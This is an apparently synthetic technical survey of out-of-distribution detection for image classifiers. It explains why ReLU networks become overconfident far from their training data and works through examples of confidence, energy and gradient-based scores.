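# Gradient-based outlier detection and classifiers that stay confident far from their training data

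## Classifiers, confidence and the detection of outliers

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assigns every new picture to a class on that list, so a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks will label a photograph of a mushroom as one of those three. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such pictures, called outliers, before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set standard tests for the problem and proposed a simple detector that rejects a picture when the classifier's confidence in its answer is low. This works fairly well on many test collections, but a standard network can also grow more confident as its input moves away from all the training data, and the detector can then miss outliers.

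The practical worry is that a classifier will fail without warning. Machine learning commonly assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Nothing guarantees this outside the laboratory. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical model that returns a confident diagnosis for a case it should have flagged for a doctor. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study networks that find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They want a monitor to run alongside the network and reject unfamiliar images during the flight. After a rejection, the system can hand the decision to a human operator or enter a safe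 state.

Dario and colleagues point out, however, that a network may classify some outliers correctly and misclassify some ordinary inputs, so outlier detection is only a rough proxy for detecting mistakes.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. Suppose a photograph gets the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For an input $x$, logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$ and $K$ classes,

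$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

Here the three exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Confidence is the largest probability, 0.844. It is always at least $1/K$, which it equals when all the logits are equal, and it approaches 1 when one logit is much larger than the rest.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so 103, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0. Because these differences enter through an exponential, increasing them can raise confidence sharply. Tripling the logits to 9, 3 and 0 raises confidence to 0.997, and multiplying the original logits by ten raises it to within about two parts in a billion of 1. The ranking of the classes is the same in all three cases.

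Most of the networks discussed here are ReLU networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and replaces negative results with zero (the "leaky" variant shrinks them instead). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Some regions extend to infinity, and there the gaps between logits can grow in proportion to the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove that confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction.

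### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector assigns each input a score $S(x)$, high for familiar inputs, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts the input if $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline the score is simply the confidence. Later methods change the score, the training or the architecture, and four families of them matter here:

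- Generative detectors model how probable the input itself is and reject inputs with a low modelled density.
- Gradient-based detectors differentiate a score or a loss, with respect to the input or to the network's weights, and use the result to separate familiar inputs from outliers; *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an early one, ODIN.
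- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes on a large collection of known outliers.
- Certified methods come with a proof that confidence stays low on a stated set of inputs, for instance on every slight alteration of a given outlier.

Researchers often compare detectors using two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random outlier. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

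For example, a classifier might give twenty familiar images confidences of 0.99 (ten images), 0.90 (nine) and 0.50 (one), and five outliers confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The AUROC is the fraction of the 100 pairs of a familiar image and an outlier in which the familiar image has the higher confidence, with ties usually counted as half. The ten images at 0.99 score higher than all five outliers, which gives 50 pairs. The nine at 0.90 score higher than three outliers each, which adds 27, and the image at 0.50 scores higher than one. The AUROC is therefore 78 out of 100, or 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The FPR95, for which lower is better, is the fraction of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images. A threshold of 0.90 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images and two of the five outliers, so the FPR95 is 40%.

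*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite, uses a different convention and treats outliers as the positive class. Its threshold has to catch 95% of outliers, and its false positives are the familiar images rejected at that threshold. In the example, that means catching all five outliers and also rejecting the ten familiar images below 0.95, so the same detector's false positive rate is 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

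Both measures depend only on how the inputs rank. Replacing every confidence $c$ in the example with $0.9 + c/10$ raises even the least confident outlier to 0.94, but leaves the AUROC at 0.78 and the FPR95 at 40%. Something similar happens in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found a mean confidence of 91%, but an AUROC of 0.90, because the real digits scored even higher. A good AUROC therefore means that a classifier is less confident on outliers than on familiar images, though it may still be highly confident on the outliers.

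### The image sets that recur

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in a hundred classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN has more than 600,000 small pictures of digits from house numbers in Google Street View, according to its Hugging Face page. ImageNet is far larger and more varied. Most researchers use the version from the ImageNet recognition contest, which has a thousand classes and about 1.2 million training images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

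Any of these can supply the familiar images in one experiment and the outliers in another. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as a "near" outlier set because it also shows single objects. They count SVHN as "far" because digits differ from animals and vehicles in meaning and in low-level statistics. Outliers from far sets tend to be easier to detect. Even a far outlier is still an ordinary photograph with ordinary pixel values, not an input at the unlimited distances that appear in proofs.

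Researchers also use artificial noise. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and half by drawing pixels at random. They then blurred the images and stretched the contrast back out to give them some smooth structure.

Some popular outlier sets for ImageNet contain many images that are not outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, define an outlier as an image that contains no object from any of the classifier's classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of the popular sets and found that 59.5% of those from Places and 57.0% of those from Species contained an ImageNet object. Such images penalise good classifiers in particular. In one case, a strong network correctly recognised oranges behind a flying fox (a bat outside the class list), and the benchmark counted its high confidence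 as an error, while a weaker network that missed the oranges was marked correct. AUROC and FPR95 figures for ImageNet are therefore somewhat suspect unless the experimenters first removed such images from the outlier sets.

### Three demands on a classifier

People who ask for a classifier that "knows when it doesn't know" may mean at least three different things. The plain CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues, a ReLU network with no special training against outliers, shows how much these meanings differ.

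One requirement for a classifier is low confidence on outliers of familiar kinds, such as photographs from another collection, and benchmarks test this. On SVHN, the plain network reached an AUROC of 0.850, which is mediocre but well above chance. Its mean confidence was 0.80 on the SVHN digits, compared with 0.949 on CIFAR-10's test images.

A stricter requirement is that confidence stay low even when an attacker alters the outlier to raise it. Such an alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, changes the pixels within a fixed limit. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is large (later work often uses 0.01), but the altered images still looked like noise. The AUROC fell to 0.035, where 0.5 is chance, so the classifier was nearly always more confident on the altered noise than on the real photographs.

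To test confidence far from the training data, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing constant until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median constant was 8.1. Scaling can push pixel values past their upper limit, so that the result is no longer a valid image, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. But when they pushed the scaled noise back into the valid range, the network still gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. The limit therefore gave this network little protection, and inputs with no natural upper limit don't have even that protection.

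A method can handle one kind of outlier well and still fail on another. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined a method that trains a classifier to be unsure about outliers near the edge of the training data, and found that the classifier still gave arbitrarily high confidence far away. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, compare several methods and report that outlier exposure does well on ordinary outliers but offers no protection against attack and no guarantee far from the training data. The networks in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) have certificates against small alterations but none for distant inputs. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't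 know* (2019) provides a guarantee for distant inputs but no certificates against small alterations.

### What "asymptotically uncertain" means

The demand about distance needs an exact form. A classifier with $K$ classes is *asymptotically uncertain* if, for almost every input $x$,

$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\ \max_{y}\ \hat p(y\mid \beta x)=\frac1K .$$

Increasing $\beta$ moves the input away from the origin along a straight line. The training data occupy a bounded region, so a large enough $\beta$ puts the input outside it. "Almost every" allows exceptional directions, but a direction chosen at random has probability zero of being one. If the largest class probability tends to $1/K$, all classes become equally probable in the limit, because the probabilities sum to 1. A classifier is *asymptotically overconfident* if its largest class probability tends to 1 instead.

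A proof that confidence stays below 1 far from the data is easy to mistake for a proof that predictions become uniform there. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, consider two-class networks that average their predictions over a range of plausible weights. They prove that confidence far from the data approaches a limit strictly below 1. Roughly, their formula divides the network's output by a measure of its spread across those weights. Both grow in proportion to distance, so the ratio settles at a constant. If the output grows as $2\beta$ and its variance as $\beta^2$, the limiting confidence is about 0.96, whereas an undecided two-class classifier would have 0.5. A detector with its threshold at 0.9 would accept such inputs no matter how far they were from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature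 Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, acknowledge that the earlier limit can fall short of uniform and modify the network so that it becomes uniform.

Even the full property only constrains confidence in the limit. It doesn't bound how far an input must be from the training data before confidence drops, so a classifier could hold 0.99 out to a million times the size of the training images and still satisfy the property. A classifier that ignores its input and always returns $1/K$ also satisfies it, but has an AUROC of 0.5 on every benchmark.

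## The proof that ReLU classifiers become certain far from their data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network is asymptotically overconfident if its weights meet one mild condition. The proof uses only how the network divides the input space into regions and the form of the softmax. It doesn't depend on the training data or the training method, so a different way of training can't avoid the result.

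Even a very small classifier can become nearly certain far from its training data. Consider one with a single input $x$ and two classes, whose logits are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Its training data lie near $x=1$ for the first class and near $x=-1$ for the second. When $x$ is positive, the logits are $x$ and 0, so confidence is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Confidence is only 0.731 at $x=1$, where the training data for the first class lie, but rises to 0.993 at $x=5$ and 0.99995 at $x=10$, far from any training example.

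### From regions to certainty

The theorem concerns an input $x$ scaled to $\beta x$, which moves outward along a ray as $\beta$ grows. The input space divides into regions on which the network is affine. Each region corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive ReLU units, so a network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ regions. Each region is also convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

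From some $\beta$ onward, the ray stays in a single region, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. If the ray kept crossing between regions forever, it would have to return to one it had left. But a convex region contains the segment between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. In the small example, the regions are the positive and negative half-lines, and a ray never leaves the half-line in which it starts.

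Inside that last region every logit is affine, so along the ray

$$f_k(\beta x)=\beta\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k .$$

Here $v_k$ is the row of the region's weight matrix that belongs to class $k$, $a_k$ is a constant, and $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is the sum of the input values weighted by that row. Each logit is a straight line in $\beta$ with slope $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. The class with the steepest line, $k^*$, eventually overtakes all the others, whatever the constants are. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its exponential gives

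$$\hat p(k^*\mid \beta x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{-\beta\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}}}.$$

Because $k^*$ has the largest slope, every $\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,x\rangle$ is positive. Each exponential in the sum therefore shrinks to zero as $\beta$ grows, and the probability of class $k^*$ tends to 1.

The formula also shows how quickly this happens. With two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by $g$, confidence passes 99.9% at about $\beta=6.9/g$. In the small example, starting from $x=1$, the difference $g$ is 1 and the classifier reaches that confidence at $x=6.9$. The distance can be very large if the slopes are nearly equal, and the theorem puts no upper limit on it.

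### When the leading classes tie

The last step needs a single steepest line. To secure one, Hein and colleagues assume that no region's matrix has two identical rows. If two classes do share a row, their logits keep a constant difference along every ray that ends in that region. When those two classes are also in the lead, confidence levels off below 1. (A tie between two losing classes does no harm, so the condition is a little stronger than the proof needs.)

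Even when rows $k$ and $l$ are distinct, their slopes are equal for inputs with $\langle v_k-v_l,x\rangle=0$. These inputs lie on a hyperplane through the origin, which has zero volume, so the theorem holds for "almost every" input.

A classifier with two inputs and logits $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has both kinds of exception. Where both inputs are positive, the rows are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and confidence tends to 1 along every ray except the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, where it stays at 0.5. Where both inputs are negative, both logits are zero and the rows are identical, so confidence is 0.5 throughout that quadrant, which contains a quarter of all directions.

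Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have identical rows unless its output was constant, but they don't prove this. The theorem would not apply to a network whose outer regions all had identical rows, but they say how to train one is a completely open problem.

### Temperatures, thresholds and other scores

Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce a classifier's overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. This also divides the slopes by $T$, but the steepest line remains the steepest. In the small example with $T=10$, confidence at $x=10$ falls from 0.99995 to 0.731, but it reaches 0.99995 again at $x=100$. Confidence on the training data at $x=1$ also drops, to 0.525. With two classes, the inputs keep the same ranking by confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

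Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because any threshold below 1 still accepts inputs that are far enough from the data. With a threshold of 0.99, the small classifier would reject its training data near 1 and accept every input beyond 4.6. With a threshold of 0.7, it would accept the training data, but also everything farther out.

Under the theorem's condition, the gap between the top two logits grows without limit in almost every direction. A rule that rejects any input with a larger gap than any in the training data would therefore catch nearly all inputs that are far enough away. Hein and colleagues' broader conclusion, that techniques which work on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs as outliers, is thus too strong. It does hold for the usual rule, which treats high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar.

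In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that other measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the class probabilities (how evenly they are spread) and the disagreement among several networks, also settle at fixed values as a single input feature grows. The proof requires every class to have a non-zero weight on every feature in the region. For an ensemble of networks, this result is weaker than Hein and colleagues' theorem, because the fixed value needn't correspond to high confidence. If half of the networks predict "cat" with certainty and the other half predict "dog", the averaged probabilities are 0.5 each. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty for an ordinary ensemble. The pattern was less apparent for an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members.

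### How much scaling it takes

Hein and colleagues' noise-scaling test gives distances, which the theorem does not. They ran it on CIFAR-10 and three other image sets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), with 10,000 noise images for each. For each set, they also tested a second network, ACET, trained to give low confidence on noise images and altered versions of them. The table gives the median scaling factor that brought each network to 99.9% confidence, and the share of images that stayed above 95% confidence after clipping to the valid pixel range.

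| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, plain network | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Above 95% confidence after clipping, plain network | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Above 95% confidence after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The plain networks become nearly certain at modest distances. ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them too, and scaling eventually brought them to 99.9% confidence. On MNIST, however, the median factor was three quadrillion. No real input is that large, so the theorem matters little in practice there. On SVHN, ACET less than doubled the median factor. On CIFAR-100, it left the median factor unchanged, but none of the clipped images stayed above 95% confidence, so the training lowered confidence inside the valid range without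 increasing the scaling needed to reach near certainty outside it. Uniform noise is also close to what ACET trained on, so this test favors it.

If pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 8.1 pushes about 88% of them above the maximum of 1, and clipping sets those back to 1. The result is a nearly white image with darker specks. High confidence on such images is weak evidence of how the network responds to unfamiliar photographs.

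### Inputs with and without a ceiling

The bounded range of pixel values is a serious objection to the theorem's relevance for photographs, since an image with a single fully white pixel can't be scaled up without leaving that range. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) ask whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as an outlier, and they note that images, text and audio all have bounded inputs. They use "far" to mean pictures from an unfamiliar collection, since software can easily check for out-of-range pixels.

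Other inputs, such as time, have no natural upper limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, given a brain scan and its date. They argue that changing the date alone is enough to make the classifier overconfident. Because the scan stays fixed, its contribution to the first layer is constant, so the theorem applies to the network as a function of time.

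This argument also requires the weight on time to differ between classes, a condition Hoffmann and Klein don't state. A network whose output doesn't depend on the date has the same confidence in every year. Ulmer and Cinà include the condition in their version of the theorem for a single growing feature.

Hoffmann and Klein trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on later ones. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For an ordinary ReLU classifier, it was 0.10 on test scans from the training years and 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022. Averaging predictions over a range of plausible last-layer weights reduced the 0.52 to 0.38. This fits the theorem, but a drop in accuracy alone also raises calibration error, and here the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weighs the three classes equally, fell from 49% to 6%. The later test set was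 also small, with 92 scans from 42 people.

Their simulation separates the two effects a little better. On artificial patients with ten levels of disease, a network that also used each patient's history was right 78% of the time within the training period and 14% outside it, where its calibration error was 0.64. Its mean confidence outside the period was therefore at most about 0.78, which is far too high for that accuracy but well short of 1. Hoffmann and Klein write that networks already reach the limiting behaviour within a few years of the training window, but the averages support only overconfidence at that range, not near-certainty.

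*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared methods for two-class problems. All the fully connected ReLU networks it tested gave extreme probabilities on outliers, while two Bayesian models of other kinds gave probabilities near 0.5. The paper suggests that the ReLU architecture itself may cause these extreme probabilities.

### Why confidence still detects many photographs

If a classifier's confidence rises with distance from its training data, it is puzzling that confidence detects outliers as well as it does on benchmarks. Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 across common image sets and networks, and they offer two explanations.

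Training tends to spread the classes evenly around the space of final-layer features, with each class in a tight cluster far from the boundaries between classes. This leaves a wide area of low confidence in the middle where outliers can land. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit and used pictures of clothing as outliers. With an ordinary trainable last layer, the AUROC was 0.986. When they froze the last layer in each of three poor arrangements, the AUROC fell to between 0.695 and 0.736, although the network still classified more than 99% of the digits correctly.

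The other explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, such as the strokes of a digit. An unfamiliar image usually lacks these features or has them in unusual combinations, so the final-layer activations are smaller and the logits are closer together. Pearce and colleagues generated roughly 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels and selected the ones a digit classifier was most confident about. These patterns were noisy, but they all somewhat resembled digits.

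Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar tendency in convolutional networks and transformers across eight image and text datasets. As inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, predictions drifted towards the best constant guess, which ignores the input. If the $K$ classes are equally common, that guess gives each a probability of $1/K$. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to features shrinking in the later layers, so that the network's constant terms determine the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

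None of this contradicts the theorem. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles every logit. An unfamiliar picture may start with a small gap between its logits, but unless the gap is zero, a large enough multiple of the picture will still produce near-certainty. Weak features therefore only delay overconfidence. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, and the delay is what matters in that range.

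Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much overconfident extrapolation harms outlier detection on benchmarks. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five image sets and used the other four as outliers. Detection by entropy gave a mean AUROC of 0.884, and replacing entropy with a density model of the final-layer features raised it to 0.926. They attribute the 0.042 difference to extrapolation and to overlap between the training classes, and the remaining 0.074 gap to a perfect score to outliers whose final-layer features coincide with those of familiar images. The split is rough, because a poor density model would move some of the loss caused by extrapolation into the second figure. Still, it suggests that the theorem describes the smaller part of the problem on ordinary photographs.

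### Smooth activations and normalisation layers

Many current networks replace ReLU with GELU or Swish, which are similar but smooth. These networks aren't affine on any region, so the proof doesn't apply as it stands, and Ulmer and Cinà left the GELU case open. But *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows in detail that GELU and Swish approach ReLU for large inputs.

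A short calculation extends the result for confidence. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. In a network of affine layers and GELU units, these small differences stay bounded as they pass from layer to layer, while the main part of each logit grows in proportion to $\beta$. The logits therefore satisfy

$$f_k(\beta x)=\beta F_k(x)+\text{a bounded remainder},$$

where $F$ is the ReLU network with the same weights and no constant terms. Whenever one of the $F_k(x)$ is larger than all the rest, confidence tends to 1. In the small example nothing changes at all. GELU multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. Since $\Phi(x)+\Phi(-x)=1$, the difference $\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(-x)$ is exactly $x$, and confidence is again 0.731, 0.993 and 0.99995 at the same three points.

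Older activations such as tanh and the sigmoid level off instead. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network continues indefinitely beyond its data as either an affine function or a saturated constant. A constant keeps confidence below 1 but can still leave it very high. With logits $5\tanh(x)$ and $-5\tanh(x)$, confidence is 0.9995 at $x=1$ and approaches 0.99995 far away.

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, also bounds the features. It subtracts the mean of a layer's features and divides by their standard deviation, so the resulting vector of $n$ features has length $\sqrt n$, however large the input. If a linear layer computes the logits directly from this vector, the gap between any two logits is at most $\sqrt n$ times the length of the difference between their weight vectors, plus a constant. This limit is often high. With 768 features and a weight difference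 of length 0.5, it allows a gap of 13.9, which corresponds to a two-class confidence of 0.999999.

Adding layer normalisation to the small example removes the effect of distance. For any positive $x$ the two features are $x$ and 0, and after normalisation they are 1 and −1. Confidence is then 0.881 at $x=1$, at $x=10$ and at a million, so it no longer approaches 1 as $x$ grows, but it doesn't fall either. Training data and distant inputs receive the same score, so the AUROC between them is 0.5. If the last layer multiplied the normalised features by 5, confidence would be 0.99995 everywhere.

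Ziomek and colleagues prove a more general bound for networks that predict a number. It applies to infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. If such a network has at least one layer normalisation, anywhere in it, its expected output is bounded over all inputs. Without any, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also trained ordinary networks on small proteins to predict a structural measurement for larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance, against 31% for the network without it. The guarantee depends on how training finds the weights, because some weights that fit the training data equally well still allow outputs of any size.

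Their theorems don't cover classifier confidence, and no result published in 2025 or 2026 appears to establish how confident a classifier with layer normalisation becomes far from its data. Bounded logits alone allow any confidence from $1/K$ up to the ceiling.

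## What energy and gradient scores do far from the data, by calculation

Far from the training data, a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles that data. Four published scores instead use the network's logits, the features in its last hidden layer, or derivatives. The definitions below come from the papers that introduced the scores, and the limits far from the data are calculated from those definitions unless a source is named.

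Like the theorem, the calculations start from the logits in a ray's last region, where the logit for class $k$ follows the straight line $\beta s_k+a_k$ with slope $s_k=\langle v_k,x\rangle$. Again, $k^*$ is the class with the largest slope. The example is still the small classifier with logits $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose training data lie near 1 and −1.

### The energy score

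Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, read a classifier's logits as a model of the inputs themselves. They treat $e^{f_y(x)}$ as an unnormalised joint density of the input $x$ and the label $y$. Summing over the labels gives a density for the input alone:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)},\qquad Z=\int\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}\,dx .$$

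The energy score is $S_E(x)=\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, and a high value marks an input as familiar. The energy is minus this score, which causes some confusion. For example, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the energy but states that outliers get lower values, which is true only of the score.

Adding 5 to every logit of an input leaves its class probabilities unchanged but raises its energy score by 5. Ordinary classification doesn't use this freedom. Grathwohl and colleagues use it to train a joint energy-based model (JEM), whose energy score is meant to follow the density of the training images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) applies the score to classifiers that are already trained.

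The energy score equals the largest logit minus the log of the confidence, so it keeps the size of the largest logit, which confidence discards. This can help detect outliers among ordinary photographs. In one published example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN digit had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Far from the data, the size of the largest logit misleads the detector. Along a ray with a single steepest logit,

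$$S_E(\beta x)=\beta s_{k^*}+a_{k^*}+\text{a remainder that tends to }0 .$$

If the largest slope is positive, the energy score grows in proportion to distance. In the small example it is $\log(1+e^x)$ for positive $x$, which is 1.31 at $x=1$ and 10.0 at $x=10$. Confidence cannot exceed 1, but the energy score has no upper limit, so the most distant inputs score as more familiar than any training example.

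The score falls only if every slope is negative. If the slopes had independent random signs, that would happen in one direction out of $2^K$, or about one in a thousand for ten classes. Real slopes aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Elflein (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, trained a ReLU network to separate three clusters of points in the plane and found that the density implied by its logits increased with distance from the clusters. He also tested a version of Liu and colleagues' method of training the classifier to give outliers low energy scores. Trained with pictures of clothing as the familiar images and random noise as the outliers, this network perfectly separated the clothing from KMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

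Elflein then left the characters' pixel values between 0 and 255 instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, fell from 1.00 to 0.307. A completely reversed ranking of two equal-sized sets also gives 0.307 ($1-\ln 2$), so apparently every unscaled character scored as more familiar than every piece of clothing.

### Is the energy score a density?

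Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input. By the formula above, $\log p(x)=S_E(x)-\log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by density. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the argument and calls the alignment provable.

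The argument holds only if $Z$ is finite. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the usual account, that $Z$ is generally impossible to evaluate exactly for images and other large inputs. For a ReLU classifier on unbounded inputs, $Z$ is infinite if the energy score rises along a whole cone of directions, and then no density exists. In the small example, $Z$ is the integral of $e^{|x|}+1$ over the whole line, which diverges.

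Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) prove in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* that, whatever the last layer's weights, $\sum_k e^{f_k}$ has an infinite integral over all possible vectors of the features $h$ that enter that layer. Elflein likewise concluded that the network trained with Liu and colleagues' method has no valid density, but he inferred this from the growth he observed rather than proving it.

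This objection doesn't apply to photographs, because their pixel values are bounded. Grathwohl and colleagues scale images to between −1 and 1, and the integral of any continuous score over that range is finite. But the resulting density can still be badly wrong. If we restrict inputs in the small example to between −10 and 10, $Z$ is about 44,071. The density then puts 63% of its probability within one unit of either end, and less than 0.04% between −2 and 2, where the training data lie.

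Liu and colleagues also argue from the training loss. Classifiers learn by minimising $-\log\hat p(y\mid x)$ for the correct label $y$, and they say this raises the energy score of the training data overall. A calculation supports them in part. If a small training step of size $\eta$ could adjust the logits of one example freely, it would change that example's energy score by

$$\eta\Big(p_y-\sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

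For the photograph with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 for cat, dog and truck, this change is $+0.117\eta$ if the correct label is cat and $-0.685\eta$ if it is truck. The step therefore raises the score of examples that the classifier already gets right and lowers the score of those it gets badly wrong. The loss has no term for inputs outside the training set, so training does not constrain their scores to stay low.

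Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) similarly object, in *Density-driven Regularization for Out-of-distribution Detection*, that classification training improves the probabilities of the labels given the input but never enforces the assumption that $e^{f_y(x)}$ is proportional to a joint density. A conference reviewer of Liu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2020 paper noted that density models were known to fail on outliers and asked whether the energy score had the same problem.

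The energy score may still rank ordinary photographs well, but the theory doesn't explain why it should, because an unmodified classifier has learned nothing that ties the score to density.

### Approximate mass

Grathwohl and colleagues proposed a second score, approximate mass, because high density alone doesn't make an input typical. A standard normal distribution over 3,072 values, the number in a CIFAR image, has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about 55 units away because there is so little volume near the centre. The region where samples fall is called the typical set.

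They reasoned that if a point has high density but lies outside the typical set, the density should change rapidly around it. Their score is therefore minus the length of the input gradient of the log-density:

$$S_M(x)=-\left\lVert\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}\right\rVert_2 .$$

Differentiating removes the constant $Z$, so a detector can compute this score even when $Z$ is infinite. But the normal distribution is a counterexample to the reasoning. The gradient of its log-density has length $\lVert x\rVert$, which is 0 at the centre and about 55 on typical samples, so the centre would count as the most familiar point under approximate mass.

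Grathwohl and colleagues tested the score on blank images, with every value set to zero. Its AUROC was 0.75 for JEM but 0.0 for an earlier energy-based model. For the earlier model, the score ranked nearly every blank image as more typical of the training data than nearly every photograph.

For a normal distribution, approximate mass does at least keep falling as an input moves away. In a ReLU network it levels off. Inside the last region, the gradient of the energy score is the average of the rows $v_k$, weighted by the class probabilities. As confidence tends to 1, this average tends to the winning row, so

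$$S_M(\beta x)\to-\lVert v_{k^*}\rVert_2 .$$

The limit doesn't depend on distance, and a network with finitely many regions has only finitely many of these limits. A threshold either rejects or accepts all sufficiently distant inputs that share a region and a winning class.

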